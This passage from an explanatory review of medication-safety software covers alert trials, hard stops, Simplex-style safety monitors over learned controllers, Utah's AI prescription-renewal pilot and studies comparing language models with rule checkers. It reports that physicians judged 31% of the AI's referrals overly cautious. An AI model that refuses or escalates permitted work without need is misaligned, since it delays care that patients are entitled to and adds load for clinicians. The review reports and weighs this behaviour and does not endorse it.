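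Two facts support taking the deaths seriously. Before the alert went live at either non-teaching hospital, the researchers had already decided to compare hospitals. The usual-care death rate there also matched the rate from two years earlier, so the comparison group did not have unusually few deaths. But the researchers grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and when a trial with no overall effect is divided into parts, some will look harmful and others beneficial by chance. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for further research.

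The researchers also could not explain how the alerts led to the deaths. Neither the extra fluids nor the number of other alerts clinicians were receiving accounted for them, and the latter result counts against alert fatigue as the cause. Perhaps the alert distracted clinicians from something more urgent, or pushed them to act when waiting would have been better. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because everyone assumed that a pop-up carried minimal risk, and the researchers concluded that this assumption had been wrong.

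Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues' (2023) follow-up trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested more specific advice. The alert appeared only if a patient with kidney injury was taking one of three kinds of drug that may affect the kidneys, and it prompted the clinician to stop that drug. Among 5,060 patients, clinicians stopped at least one such drug within a day for 61.1% of the alert group and 55.9% of the usual-care group. Death, dialysis or worsening injury occurred in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the usual-care group, and deaths alone were 10.0% and 11.2%. Both differences could be due to chance.

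Patients on one kind of drug, acid reducers called proton pump inhibitors, did seem to benefit. But in a causal analysis, stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of that benefit, so either the alert helped in some other way or the result was due to chance. The trial was also a rare direct test of alert fatigue, and the alert worked about equally well regardless of how many of these alerts a clinician had already seen.

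*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients, including both of these trials. The risk of death with alerts was 0.96 times the risk without them (plausible range 0.89 to 1.03), so a 10% reduction in deaths is unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. Kidney injury worsened less often with alerts, especially when they came with recommendations for care. Dialysis was more common with alerts, but the evidence for that was very uncertain, and the increase could mean that patients were treated earlier or that they were treated unnecessarily.

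Results again differed by study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) counted ten earlier non-randomised studies of kidney-injury alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials were less favourable. A hospital that compares its own results before and after introducing an alert should expect the same bias towards favourable results.

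These trials cannot settle whether the warfarin alert is useful. Kidney injury has many causes and no single proven treatment, so a doctor who reads a warning about it may not know what to do next. A doctor warned about a warfarin interaction can choose another antibiotic, lower the dose or book a blood test. Such an alert has a better chance of preventing harm if the doctor did not already know about the interaction and carries out any promised monitoring. No study described here shows that dismissible interaction alerts reduce deaths.

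## Rules that block or act without asking

An alert leaves the decision with the doctor, so a false alarm takes only some of the doctor's time and attention. If the rule's result takes effect automatically, a mistake can keep a drug from a patient who needs it. Errors in the extracted facts also do more damage in this case. For example, if a language model adds a false warfarin entry, a block delays the antibiotic until somebody corrects the record.

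Hospitals can choose how much force to give a rule:

| Degree | What the software does | What the doctor must do to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Shows a message beside the order | Nothing |
| Alert needing a reason | Interrupts the order | Give a reason |
| Password override | Holds the order | Get a password from a colleague, such as a pharmacist |
| Hard stop | Refuses the order | Change the order |
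| Automatic action | Carries out the rule's result | Notice the action and reverse it |

In the earlier example of 10,000 orders, a rule raised 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones, and doctors acted on 80% of the correct ones. Turning that rule into a hard stop would block the other 18 dangerous orders. It would also block 990 safe orders, or 55 for each extra dangerous one, so whether to use a hard stop depends on how much harm blocking a safe order does.

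### A trial of blocking the warfarin order

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a University of Pennsylvania trial of a near hard stop alert for ordering warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination. In August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to the alert and 986 to the existing phone calls. Nearly all were resident physicians.

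Clinicians saw an alert that prescribing the two drugs together was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. In that case, they could call the pharmacy to get the order through. They could also state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts. To order warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic, they had to stop the antibiotic first.

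The researchers counted a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%). In the control group, the software recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and clinicians did not reorder the drug on 20 of them (14%). Strom and Schinnar describe the alert group as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure refers to odds. Clinicians reordered in 43% of cases with the alert and 86% without it, a reduction of about half. The alert worked best in the first three months and then steadily weakened, although the groups still differed at the end.

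The block also disrupted treatment for four of the 52 patients the alerts concerned. One received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively when they should have. The other two had their warfarin delayed, by one day and three days. The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused.

The university's ethics board nevertheless judged the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, about a month early. The board had at first doubted whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group, because it was so sure the alert would work.

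The trial doesn't establish whether the block did more harm than good. The researchers looked for delays the alert caused but did not count the bleeds it may have prevented. With about 50 affected patients in each group, they would probably have missed a difference in bleeding anyway. The trial does show that a phone line for urgent cases was not enough to protect every patient who needed the blocked drug. A hospital could keep each blocked order on a list of open tasks until a doctor replaces it or decides the patient can do without it, but the trial did not test this.

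A hard stop makes more sense when almost no patient should get the drug. HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* gives Strom's example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. Delaying acne treatment does little harm, but delaying an antibiotic can be fatal.

### Asking a pharmacist for a password

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan makes doctors talk to a pharmacist before they override a serious drug interaction alert. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a year of these alerts in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. The alerts covered only pairs of drugs listed in the official product information as not to be combined. To override one, the doctor had to contact the pharmacy for a random password that changed daily, then select a reason.

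The software recorded 1,449 alerts, but many were repeats. Some doctors thought the "cancel" button would dismiss the warning, found that it had cancelled their order, and entered the order again. Others cancelled on purpose, then reconsidered and reordered. After the researchers merged repeats for the same doctor, patient and pair of drugs, 170 alerts remained, out of 268,622 prescriptions. Doctors cancelled the order after 59 of these alerts (34.7%) and obtained a password for the other 111 (65.3%).

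That override rate is lower than the average of about 80% for ordinary interaction alerts, but doctors still went ahead with most of the orders. The study had no comparison group, so the lower rate may reflect the choice of more serious interactions. The overrides were at least deliberate, because nobody could get a password by clicking without reading. Doctors most often overrode the warning about combining statins with fibrates, two kinds of drug that lower blood fats, going ahead with 35 such orders and cancelling 8.

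Nasuhara and colleagues followed the patients' records for up to 28 months and found no harm from the drug combinations. With only 111 overrides, however, the true rate of harm could still be nearly 3%. The reasons doctors selected were of little use because nearly all chose "others". The researchers consider the password useful for safety but possibly too much work for doctors. They suggest switching off a warning once the same doctor has overridden it for the same patient and drugs.

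### Dose limits and automatic protocols

Many infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, contain a library of dose limits. Suppose a hospital gives a drug a soft limit of 10 milligrams an hour and a hard limit of 20. A nurse who enters 12 sees a warning and can confirm the dose. A nurse who enters 50 instead of 5.0 cannot start the pump. Neither limit catches an 8 entered in place of a 5. A lower hard limit would catch more slips, but it would also block high doses that patients occasionally need.

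Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues tested pumps with such warnings on heart-surgery patients and reported in 2005 that serious medication errors did not fall significantly. Nurses often did not use the drug library and overrode many of the warnings. Because nurses could override the warnings, the trial provides little evidence about hard limits.

Other software calculates the treatment. In intensive care, a nurse can enter a patient's latest blood glucose and receive a new insulin rate. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* lists a trial in Atlanta that compared computer support for insulin infusions with a standard paper algorithm. Both groups received insulin by rule, so the trial could not compare rules with doctors' judgement.

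One commercial ventilator system measures a patient's breathing every few minutes and automatically raises or lowers its support by fixed rules. When the patient needs little help, it notifies the staff, who decide whether to remove the breathing tube. In a trial of 144 patients reported by François Lellouche and colleagues in 2006, the system shortened the median time to wean patients off the ventilator from five days to three. Two years later, Louise Rose and colleagues found no significant difference in an Australian unit, perhaps because experienced nurses there already adjusted the ventilators often.

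People with diabetes use automatic rules at home. Richard Bergenstal and colleagues tested an insulin pump that stops delivering insulin for up to two hours when a glucose sensor reading falls to a set limit and the wearer doesn't respond. The rule can act while the wearer is asleep, when an alert might not wake them. In the 2013 trial of 247 people, a measure combining the depth and length of night-time glucose lows was 37.5% lower with this feature, and average glucose control did not get worse.

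### How engineers guarantee that a system stays safe

Outside medicine, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, a general design in which a complex controller works under the supervision of a simple one. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks its proposed actions, and if one would take the machine out of a defined safe region, the simple controller, which engineers have verified, takes over.

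Let x be the machine's current state, u the proposed action and w a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The function f(x, u, w) gives the next state, and S is the safe set, which contains no harmful states. The monitor applies this condition:

allow u only if f(x, u, w) is in S for every possible w.

Otherwise the simple controller chooses its own action, b(x). Engineers must prove beforehand that this backup always works:

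f(x, b(x), w) is in S for every x in S and every possible w.

If the machine starts in S, it stays in S after every step, whichever controller acted. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can replace it with a learned model and keep the guarantee.

The safe set must exclude states where nothing has gone wrong yet but failure can no longer be prevented. A vehicle that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 65 metres from a wall and the complex controller proposes holding the speed for another second, the monitor allows it because 45 metres would remain. At 55 metres the same action would leave only 35, so the monitor refuses and the simple controller brakes. At 35 metres and the same speed, the vehicle has not hit anything yet, but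 no action can prevent the crash.

Shielding applies the same idea to learned controllers. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Software computes a shield from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield either gives the program a list of safe actions or replaces its unsafe choices. It can also do this during training, when the program makes most of its mistakes.

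These guarantees hold only if engineers can measure the state accurately enough, predict the effects of every action within known limits, and supply a backup that works from anywhere in the safe set. For the patient on warfarin, a hospital would need to know how well the blood clots now and how much the antibiotic will change that. Patients vary widely in their response to warfarin, and a blood test measures clotting only at the time of the sample.

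Finding a safe backup action is even harder. A vehicle can brake, but refusing the antibiotic leaves the infection untreated, as the Pennsylvania trial showed. For some patients, neither giving nor withholding the drug is safe. The insulin pump is closer to the engineering design because its sensor measures glucose every few minutes and most people can safely go without insulin for two hours. They can't do so for a whole day, so the rule needs its time limit. Even here, nobody can prove the safety guarantee, because sensors drift and people respond to insulin differently from day to day.

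### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether software can authorise prescriptions. Its first pilot covers renewals, which normally require a licensed prescriber. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the office and Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through an AI system, signed the agreement in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for a year, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

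Written rules let the AI renew only drugs on an approved list, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and bar it from starting a drug or changing a dose. The list excludes controlled substances. Patients must verify their identity and photograph a prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks that the name matches and then searches Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription.

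Within these limits, the AI reads the photograph, collects information from the patient and recommends either a renewal or a physician's review. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the AI must refer a case to a physician if the patient describes worrying symptoms or if it detects a possible drug interaction. The design therefore resembles a shield around a learned system more than a rule engine that makes each decision. It is weaker than a shield in one respect, because the rule about worrying symptoms works only if the AI recognises them in the patient's answers.

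For now a licensed practitioner authorises every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious.

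These figures come from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample. The 97% is also generous, because a renewal needed only one physician's approval to count, even if the other had doubts. More importantly, the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, both physicians could wrongly agree with it. As a possible remedy, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

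The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. It reports no serious safety incidents, and no disagreement between the AI and clinicians that Doctronic rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, officials add that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, and they describe the AI's caution as a good sign.

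In the second phase, the AI will send renewals straight to pharmacists, and physicians will check 10% of its decisions. Originally, the company could apply to move on after 250 prescriptions in total, barely more than one for each of the 191 drugs on the first list. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 separately, and the state must still approve the change. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be consistent with a true error rate of about 1.2%. The office also reports that two drugs have come off the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can cause them.

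In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the state vets each company's safety plan and monitors the pilot closely. In early November the pilot was still running and in its first phase.

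Utah has also approved pilots that go beyond renewals. Three that it added in October could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). Another company, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams. Hard stops exclude patients under 18, pregnant patients and anyone whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. Two physicians must first approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only after the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no hard stops across hundreds of cases.

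The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says any future proposal for new prescriptions must also have "deterministic, rules-based guardrails". But the acne limit depends on a severity score that the AI assigns. If the AI scores a severe case as 3, the rule will let the patient through even though it is working correctly.

### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026 the state published draft legislation for its 2027 session and asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI:

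- An assistive system drafts notes or makes suggestions, and a licensed provider must decide before anything happens to the patient.
- A directive system follows an approved protocol and takes clinical action before any provider has looked at the case.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, treats patients or writes prescriptions without meaningful review.

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

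For a review to count as meaningful, a licensed provider must judge each output for the particular patient before the patient receives it, and must be able to change or reject it. The draft says that none of the following is enough:

- checking only a sample of outputs
- reviewing an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software ran or that nobody left a form unfinished, and nothing more
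- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- giving a clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge them

Doctronic's second phase would fail this test, because physicians would check only a sample. Its first phase could also fail if reviewers had too little information about the patient or too many requests to handle. Regulators would have to decide how many requests are too many. The research on alerts suggests that regulators should measure how often reviewers catch mistakes instead of counting approvals.

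If the law covers rule engines at all, an ordinary warfarin alert would be assistive. A ventilator that changes its own settings looks directive. The classification of a hard stop is less clear because refusing an order may not count as a clinical action, even though it can delay treatment as a doctor's decision can.

For systems that act before review, the draft would let patients sue whoever controls the system as if that party were a health care provider. This includes anyone with the authority or practical ability to configure or disable the system. Nonalgorithmic points out that the wording does not exclude hospitals, so a hospital that chose the limits for such a system might have to pay for harm those limits caused.

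## Which decisions suit rules and which suit learned models

A hospital that wants software to check orders for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can leave the check to written rules, to a learned model, or to both. The model might be a language model that reads the whole chart, or a simpler program that learns patterns from past orders. For a patient on warfarin, the four possible arrangements go wrong in different ways:

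| Arrangement | Error that remains | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules decide alone | Nobody wrote a rule for the danger, or the warfarin appears only in a note | A pharmacist who reads the chart, or testers who enter dangerous orders |
| A model proposes treatment and rules can veto it | The model proposes something harmful that no rule forbids | The doctor who reviews the proposal |
| Rules raise alerts and a model filters them | The model removes a correct warfarin alert | Someone who checks the removed alerts |
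| A model decides alone | The model overlooks the warfarin, perhaps only on some runs | Experts who review a sample of the orders it passed |

All four can also block a safe order, but the doctor will notice that, unlike a missing alert.

*Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a wound-care system in which rules can veto a model. If the model's answer contains a banned phrase, such as certain dosage instructions, the software replaces the answer with a safety warning. This catches only the phrases on the banned list. The fixed part of the system can also cause errors, because it fills in missing wound measurements as zero, so an unmeasured wound could look healed.

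### Adding up the expected harm

A hospital can compare the arrangements by adding up the harm from both kinds of error:

expected harm = missed dangers × cost of a miss + false blocks × cost of a false block

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the earlier rule now blocks every order it flags. Out of 10,000 orders, it would block 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 990 safe ones. If each blocked safe order counts as 1 unit of harm and each missed dangerous order as 50, the rule's expected harm is 10 × 50 + 990 × 1 = 1,490.

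An early model misses 30 dangerous orders and blocks 198 safe ones. Its harm is 30 × 50 + 198 = 1,698, so the hospital should keep the rule. A newer model also blocks 198 safe orders but misses only 15 dangerous ones, which lowers its harm to 948. With 198 safe orders blocked, the hospital should switch to the model once it misses 25 or fewer dangerous orders. The rule misses only 10, but it blocks far more safe orders than the model does.

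If a miss does more harm, the earlier answer can become the right one again. The next table uses the newer model and assumes that the model and the rule make their mistakes independently. A veto blocks an order if either one flags it, while a filter blocks it only if both do.

| Arrangement | Missed dangers | False blocks | Harm if a miss costs 50 | Harm if a miss costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
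| Rules alone | 10 | 990 | 1,490 | 3,990 |
| Model with rule veto | 1.5 | 1,168 | 1,243 | 1,618 |
| Rules with model filter | 23.5 | 20 | 1,195 | 7,070 |
| Model alone | 15 | 198 | 948 | 4,698 |

The model alone does the least harm if a miss counts as 50 units of harm. At 300 units, the veto does the least harm by a wide margin and the filter does the most. In practice, the rule and the model would miss some of the same cases, because neither can detect warfarin that nobody recorded, so a veto would catch fewer dangers than it does here.

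The hospital has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and people will disagree about how many delayed antibiotics are as bad as one serious bleed. It also needs error rates from its own patients, since published comparisons give only rough estimates.

### Language models against rule-based software

Most direct comparisons concern drug interactions. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, as OpenAI offered it in September 2025, on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Turkey. The researchers asked it to report only major interactions and combinations to avoid. The model raised 726 alerts. UpToDate, a widely used rule-based checker, rated only 80 of these as major or to be avoided and found no interaction in 349. The model also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rates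 as major.

Some of the extra alerts may be for deliberate combinations, such as two blood-pressure drugs, which the researchers did not count as interactions but did not tell the model to ignore. The paper's sensitivity figure of 69.8% measures how well the model distinguished major interactions from forbidden ones, not how many it detected. The patient counts conflict, since the paper reports that UpToDate found nothing in at least half of the patients but also that it found a serious interaction in 84 of the 101. The alert counts are therefore more useful than the sensitivity figure or the patient counts.

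Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, included one interacting pair in each list of four to six drugs. GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B identified the pair in 69% to 80% of lists. The correct answers came from the reference database LexiDrug, and as Blotske and colleagues point out, rule-based software finds every interaction in its own database. On this test, a model could therefore at best match software that uses LexiDrug. *DART* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did about as well as four web-based checkers, or better. All of these models predate the current generation.

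Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, used real prescriptions and let the rule software make mistakes. They checked 100 hospital patients' records for five kinds of problem, including wrong doses and interactions. A senior pharmacist with access to the researchers' drug database found 37 errors in these 500 checks. The same pharmacist had first worked from memory. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

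| Checker | Errors found, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| The hospital's rule system | 25 | 23 |
| Hybrid system | 26 | 9 |

In this hybrid, a language model breaks the check into small tasks, a fixed program looks up the relevant limits and interactions, and a language model gives the verdict. The hybrid found only one more error than the rules, so its main advantage was fewer false alarms. The rules missed every error that depended on the patient belonging to a special group, such as people with poor kidney function. Zhu and colleagues explain that the information identifying these patients is often in notes and laboratory reports that the rules did not read.

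The hybrid did worst at judging whether a patient had a reason to receive a drug. It flagged ordinary salt solution, which hospitals use to dissolve drugs and flush lines, because the package leaflet doesn't list those uses. The comparison favours the hybrid because the pharmacist who set the answer key used the hybrid's database.

#### Dosing and medication reviews

In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on textbook prescriptions with 14 types of error, including wrong doses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025, did best, and leading models matched or beat hospital pharmacists on some tasks. The pharmacists took a closed-book exam, and Yang and colleagues did not test rule software on the same questions.

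Real patient cases are harder for learned models. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, on the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem and correctly found no problem in 59 of the 71 who did not. But it identified every problem and the right remedy, or correctly found nothing to change, for only 130 patients (46.9%). The clinician who judged the model's answers could see them while reviewing each case, which probably made the scores too high.

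Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors. In several of these, the model invented the contents of Monomil XL, a heart drug, which any drug table would have given correctly. Far more often, the model applied a sensible guideline to the wrong patient. For example, it recommended restarting every heart drug for a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months earlier. It also treated two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, although the patient needed both tablets for a 3.75-milligram dose. A simple rule against duplicate drugs would also have flagged the two ramipril tablets as a duplicate, so replacing the model with rules would have fixed the drug facts but not necessarily these recommendations.

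Models can still be useful when a clinician makes the decision. Normand and colleagues cite a trial covering almost 40,000 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics, in which clinicians with a GPT-4o safety check made 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians with no safety software. The trial did not test a rule-based check, so it does not show whether rules would have done as well.

#### Triage

Hospitals commonly use NEWS2, a written score that adds points for abnormal vital signs, to decide which patients need urgent attention. *Predicting acute clinical deterioration with interpretable machine learning* compared NEWS2 with a learned model that combines many small decision trees. When both caught 87% of deteriorating patients, the learned model raised 9.4 alerts a day and NEWS2 raised 12.0. The model also used laboratory results, notes and records of earlier care. When it used only vital signs, its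 alerts were correct about as often as those from NEWS2, so the improvement came mostly from the extra information.

This older model predicts deterioration instead of assigning patients to a queue, and it is not a language model, so its performance is weak evidence of how a current language model would compare with triage rules.

### Does combining them help?

Zhu and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed, using more than 1,000 invented prescriptions that contained errors. The full system scored 0.86 on F1, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.66 for a model that read the whole package leaflet and 0.45 for a model working from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cases by breaking the instructions in the leaflets, so the test favors systems that look things up. Narrowing what the model reads also helped MedDEx. In tests by Lu and colleagues,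 its agreement with clinicians' treatment plans fell by 15.7 points when the model received all nine guidelines instead of the one the rules had selected.

In the Korean system that sends its alerts to pharmacists, either the rules or the learned model can raise an alert. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes 44 rules about the patient, 1,129 interaction rules and a model that predicts whether a pharmacist would intervene. The system covers blood thinners, including warfarin. Across three hospitals, it flagged all 120 prescriptions that needed a change and raised 522 alerts in total.

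The result fits the invented example, where blocking on either signal produced few misses and many false alarms. But catching 120 out of 120 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 2.5%. The paper also doesn't report accuracy separately for the rules and the model, so a hospital can't tell how many errors only one of them caught.

### Learned filters and the alerts they lose

A learned filter could remove many of the false alarms that clinicians now dismiss by hand. In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found ten studies, as of May 2023, of learned systems that improve hospital medication alerts. Hospitals had put only two of the systems into practice, and none of the studies tested its system at another hospital. A more recent review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician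 prescribing patterns*, still reports that only single-site studies have shown that suppressing alerts with learned models is feasible.

Chen, Chokshi and colleagues built and tested a filter at New York University's hospital system for an alert that reminds doctors to offer the shingles vaccine (*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, 2020). Doctors ordered the vaccine after only about 6% of these alerts. The model predicted whether a doctor would respond, based largely on that doctor's past clicks, and removed the alerts least likely to get a response.

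In past data, doctors had responded to only 15 of the 6,490 alerts that the model would have removed. The researchers then switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. It removed 44% of alerts. Doctors placed an average of 326 vaccine orders a week with the filter on and 331 with it off, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody could measure how doctors would have responded to the removed alerts.

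This evidence does not transfer easily to warfarin. After a missed vaccine reminder, the patient can get the vaccine at the next visit, but a missed warfarin warning may lead to bleeding. The filter also learned which alerts doctors ignore, not which alerts are wrong. Masud and colleagues warn that training on users' responses can perpetuate poor decisions. If a doctor habitually dismisses correct warfarin alerts, such a filter would learn to hide them from that doctor.

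Language models can filter alarms too. In *Veritas-RPM* (2026), several language-model agents review alarms from patients who measure their vital signs at home. In simulated cases, they suppressed 83.7% of false alarms. That figure excludes real emergencies, so a filter that suppressed every alarm would score 100%. The software also forces a final decision on every case, which the paper presents as a strength because it spares staff unresolved cases. For a patient who may be in danger, passing a doubtful alarm to a nurse would be safer.

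A model can instead suggest improvements to the rules. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a program that learned from almost three million alerts and produced 1,727 suggestions for improving them. Staff can read a proposed exception, try it on old charts and reject it if it would hide something important. This takes more work than using a model to filter alerts, but it lets people decide which alerts to remove.

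### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow, if a readable model performs as well. Rudin thinks such a model often exists when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. With such data, many models tend to predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

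Rudin's best-known example predicts whether a person will be arrested again, using three short if-then rules about age, sex and past offences that a program learned from Florida court data. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin also objects to explaining a black box afterwards with a simpler model. The explanation will sometimes be wrong unless the two models always match, in which case people could use the simpler one to make the decision.

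This argument supports making decisions readable, but not necessarily having experts write the rules by hand, since a program learned the arrest rules from data. The NEWS2 comparison fits the argument fairly well, because the complex model had little advantage over the written score when both used the same vital signs. Readability is open to dispute, as the amiodarone failure showed.

A readable program can still be inaccurate. Xu and colleagues had several language models write rule programs for the same prediction tasks. On one dataset, the program from a DeepSeek model correctly identified 86% of the people with the outcome but only 26% of those without it. The program from Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified 72% and 50%. A hospital would still need to measure each program's errors and decide whether missed cases or false alarms are worse.

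#### Dangers that no rule covers

Critics of written rules point to cases the rule writers did not foresee, such as the cholera patient for whom MYCIN recommended only an antibiotic. Learned systems can sometimes detect such cases. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) describes software that learns how doctors usually treat similar patients and flags departures, such as a missing drug or laboratory test, without needing a separate rule for each omission.

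*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports on MedAware, a commercial system that learns to find unusual prescriptions. At two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of alerts clinically valid, which means many of the extra alerts were worthwhile.

At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, the learned system MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules, and its alerts were five times more relevant. If that means the share of relevant alerts was five times higher, the hospital received about a twentieth as many relevant alerts as before. The rules may have repeated the same warnings many times, or MedAware may have missed dangers that the rules caught.

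How often clinicians order a treatment is not a reliable sign of whether it is right. In the Pennsylvania trial, clinicians without the block usually went ahead with warfarin and the antibiotic. A program that learned from their orders might well have classified the combination as normal.

#### The record of learned systems

The machine learning researcher Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The tax problems described earlier look like another example, since newer language models far outscored a hybrid with incomplete rules.

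But a Go program can play millions of games and find out who won each one. A hospital rarely learns whether a particular alert would have prevented a bleed, and it can't let a program practise on patients. Sutton's argument is therefore more convincing for reading patients' notes, where people can check many examples, than for deciding about rare injuries.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London responded to demands for explainable medical AI by arguing that hospitals should care more about careful testing than about readable reasoning. Doctors have long prescribed drugs because trials showed that they help, even when nobody fully understood why. The comparison is imperfect because a drug stays the same after its trial, while a vendor can change a model overnight. A hospital that accepts London's argument should therefore keep using the version it tested and test any update before adopting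 it.

### Repeatability, rare events and changing patients

Normand and colleagues ran their model ten times on the same records, and its scores stayed steady for only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%). It was more consistent about whether anything was wrong at all. If it flagged a patient once, it did so again 96.4% of the time, but a patient it had not flagged stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. A doctor could therefore get a warning on Tuesday about a patient the model had not flagged on Monday, with no change in the record. Engineers can reduce this variation by keeping the model's version and settings constant.

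Rules have a clear advantage for rare dangers. A pharmacist can write a rule after reading one convincing case report, but the past orders used to train a model may contain no example of the danger. According to *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, language models did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training. The review covers older models. A current model can look up a new guideline if the hospital gives it access, but it still has to find the right passage and apply it every time.

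Both kinds of system can fail when moved to another hospital or when patients and routines change. The learned part of the Korean system was trained mostly on one hospital's orders from 2020. It raised a larger share of the alerts at one of the other hospitals, probably because more laboratory results were missing there. Some of those alerts may have been useful, since a patient on a blood thinner needs regular tests, but others may only have reflected how the hospital stored its data.

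Retraining can help a model keep up, but the retrained model is no longer the one the hospital tested. Chen and colleagues retrained their filter every day and reset its threshold so that it would remove about half of the alerts. If the hospital had improved the alerts so that most were useful, this method would still have set the threshold to hide about half of them.

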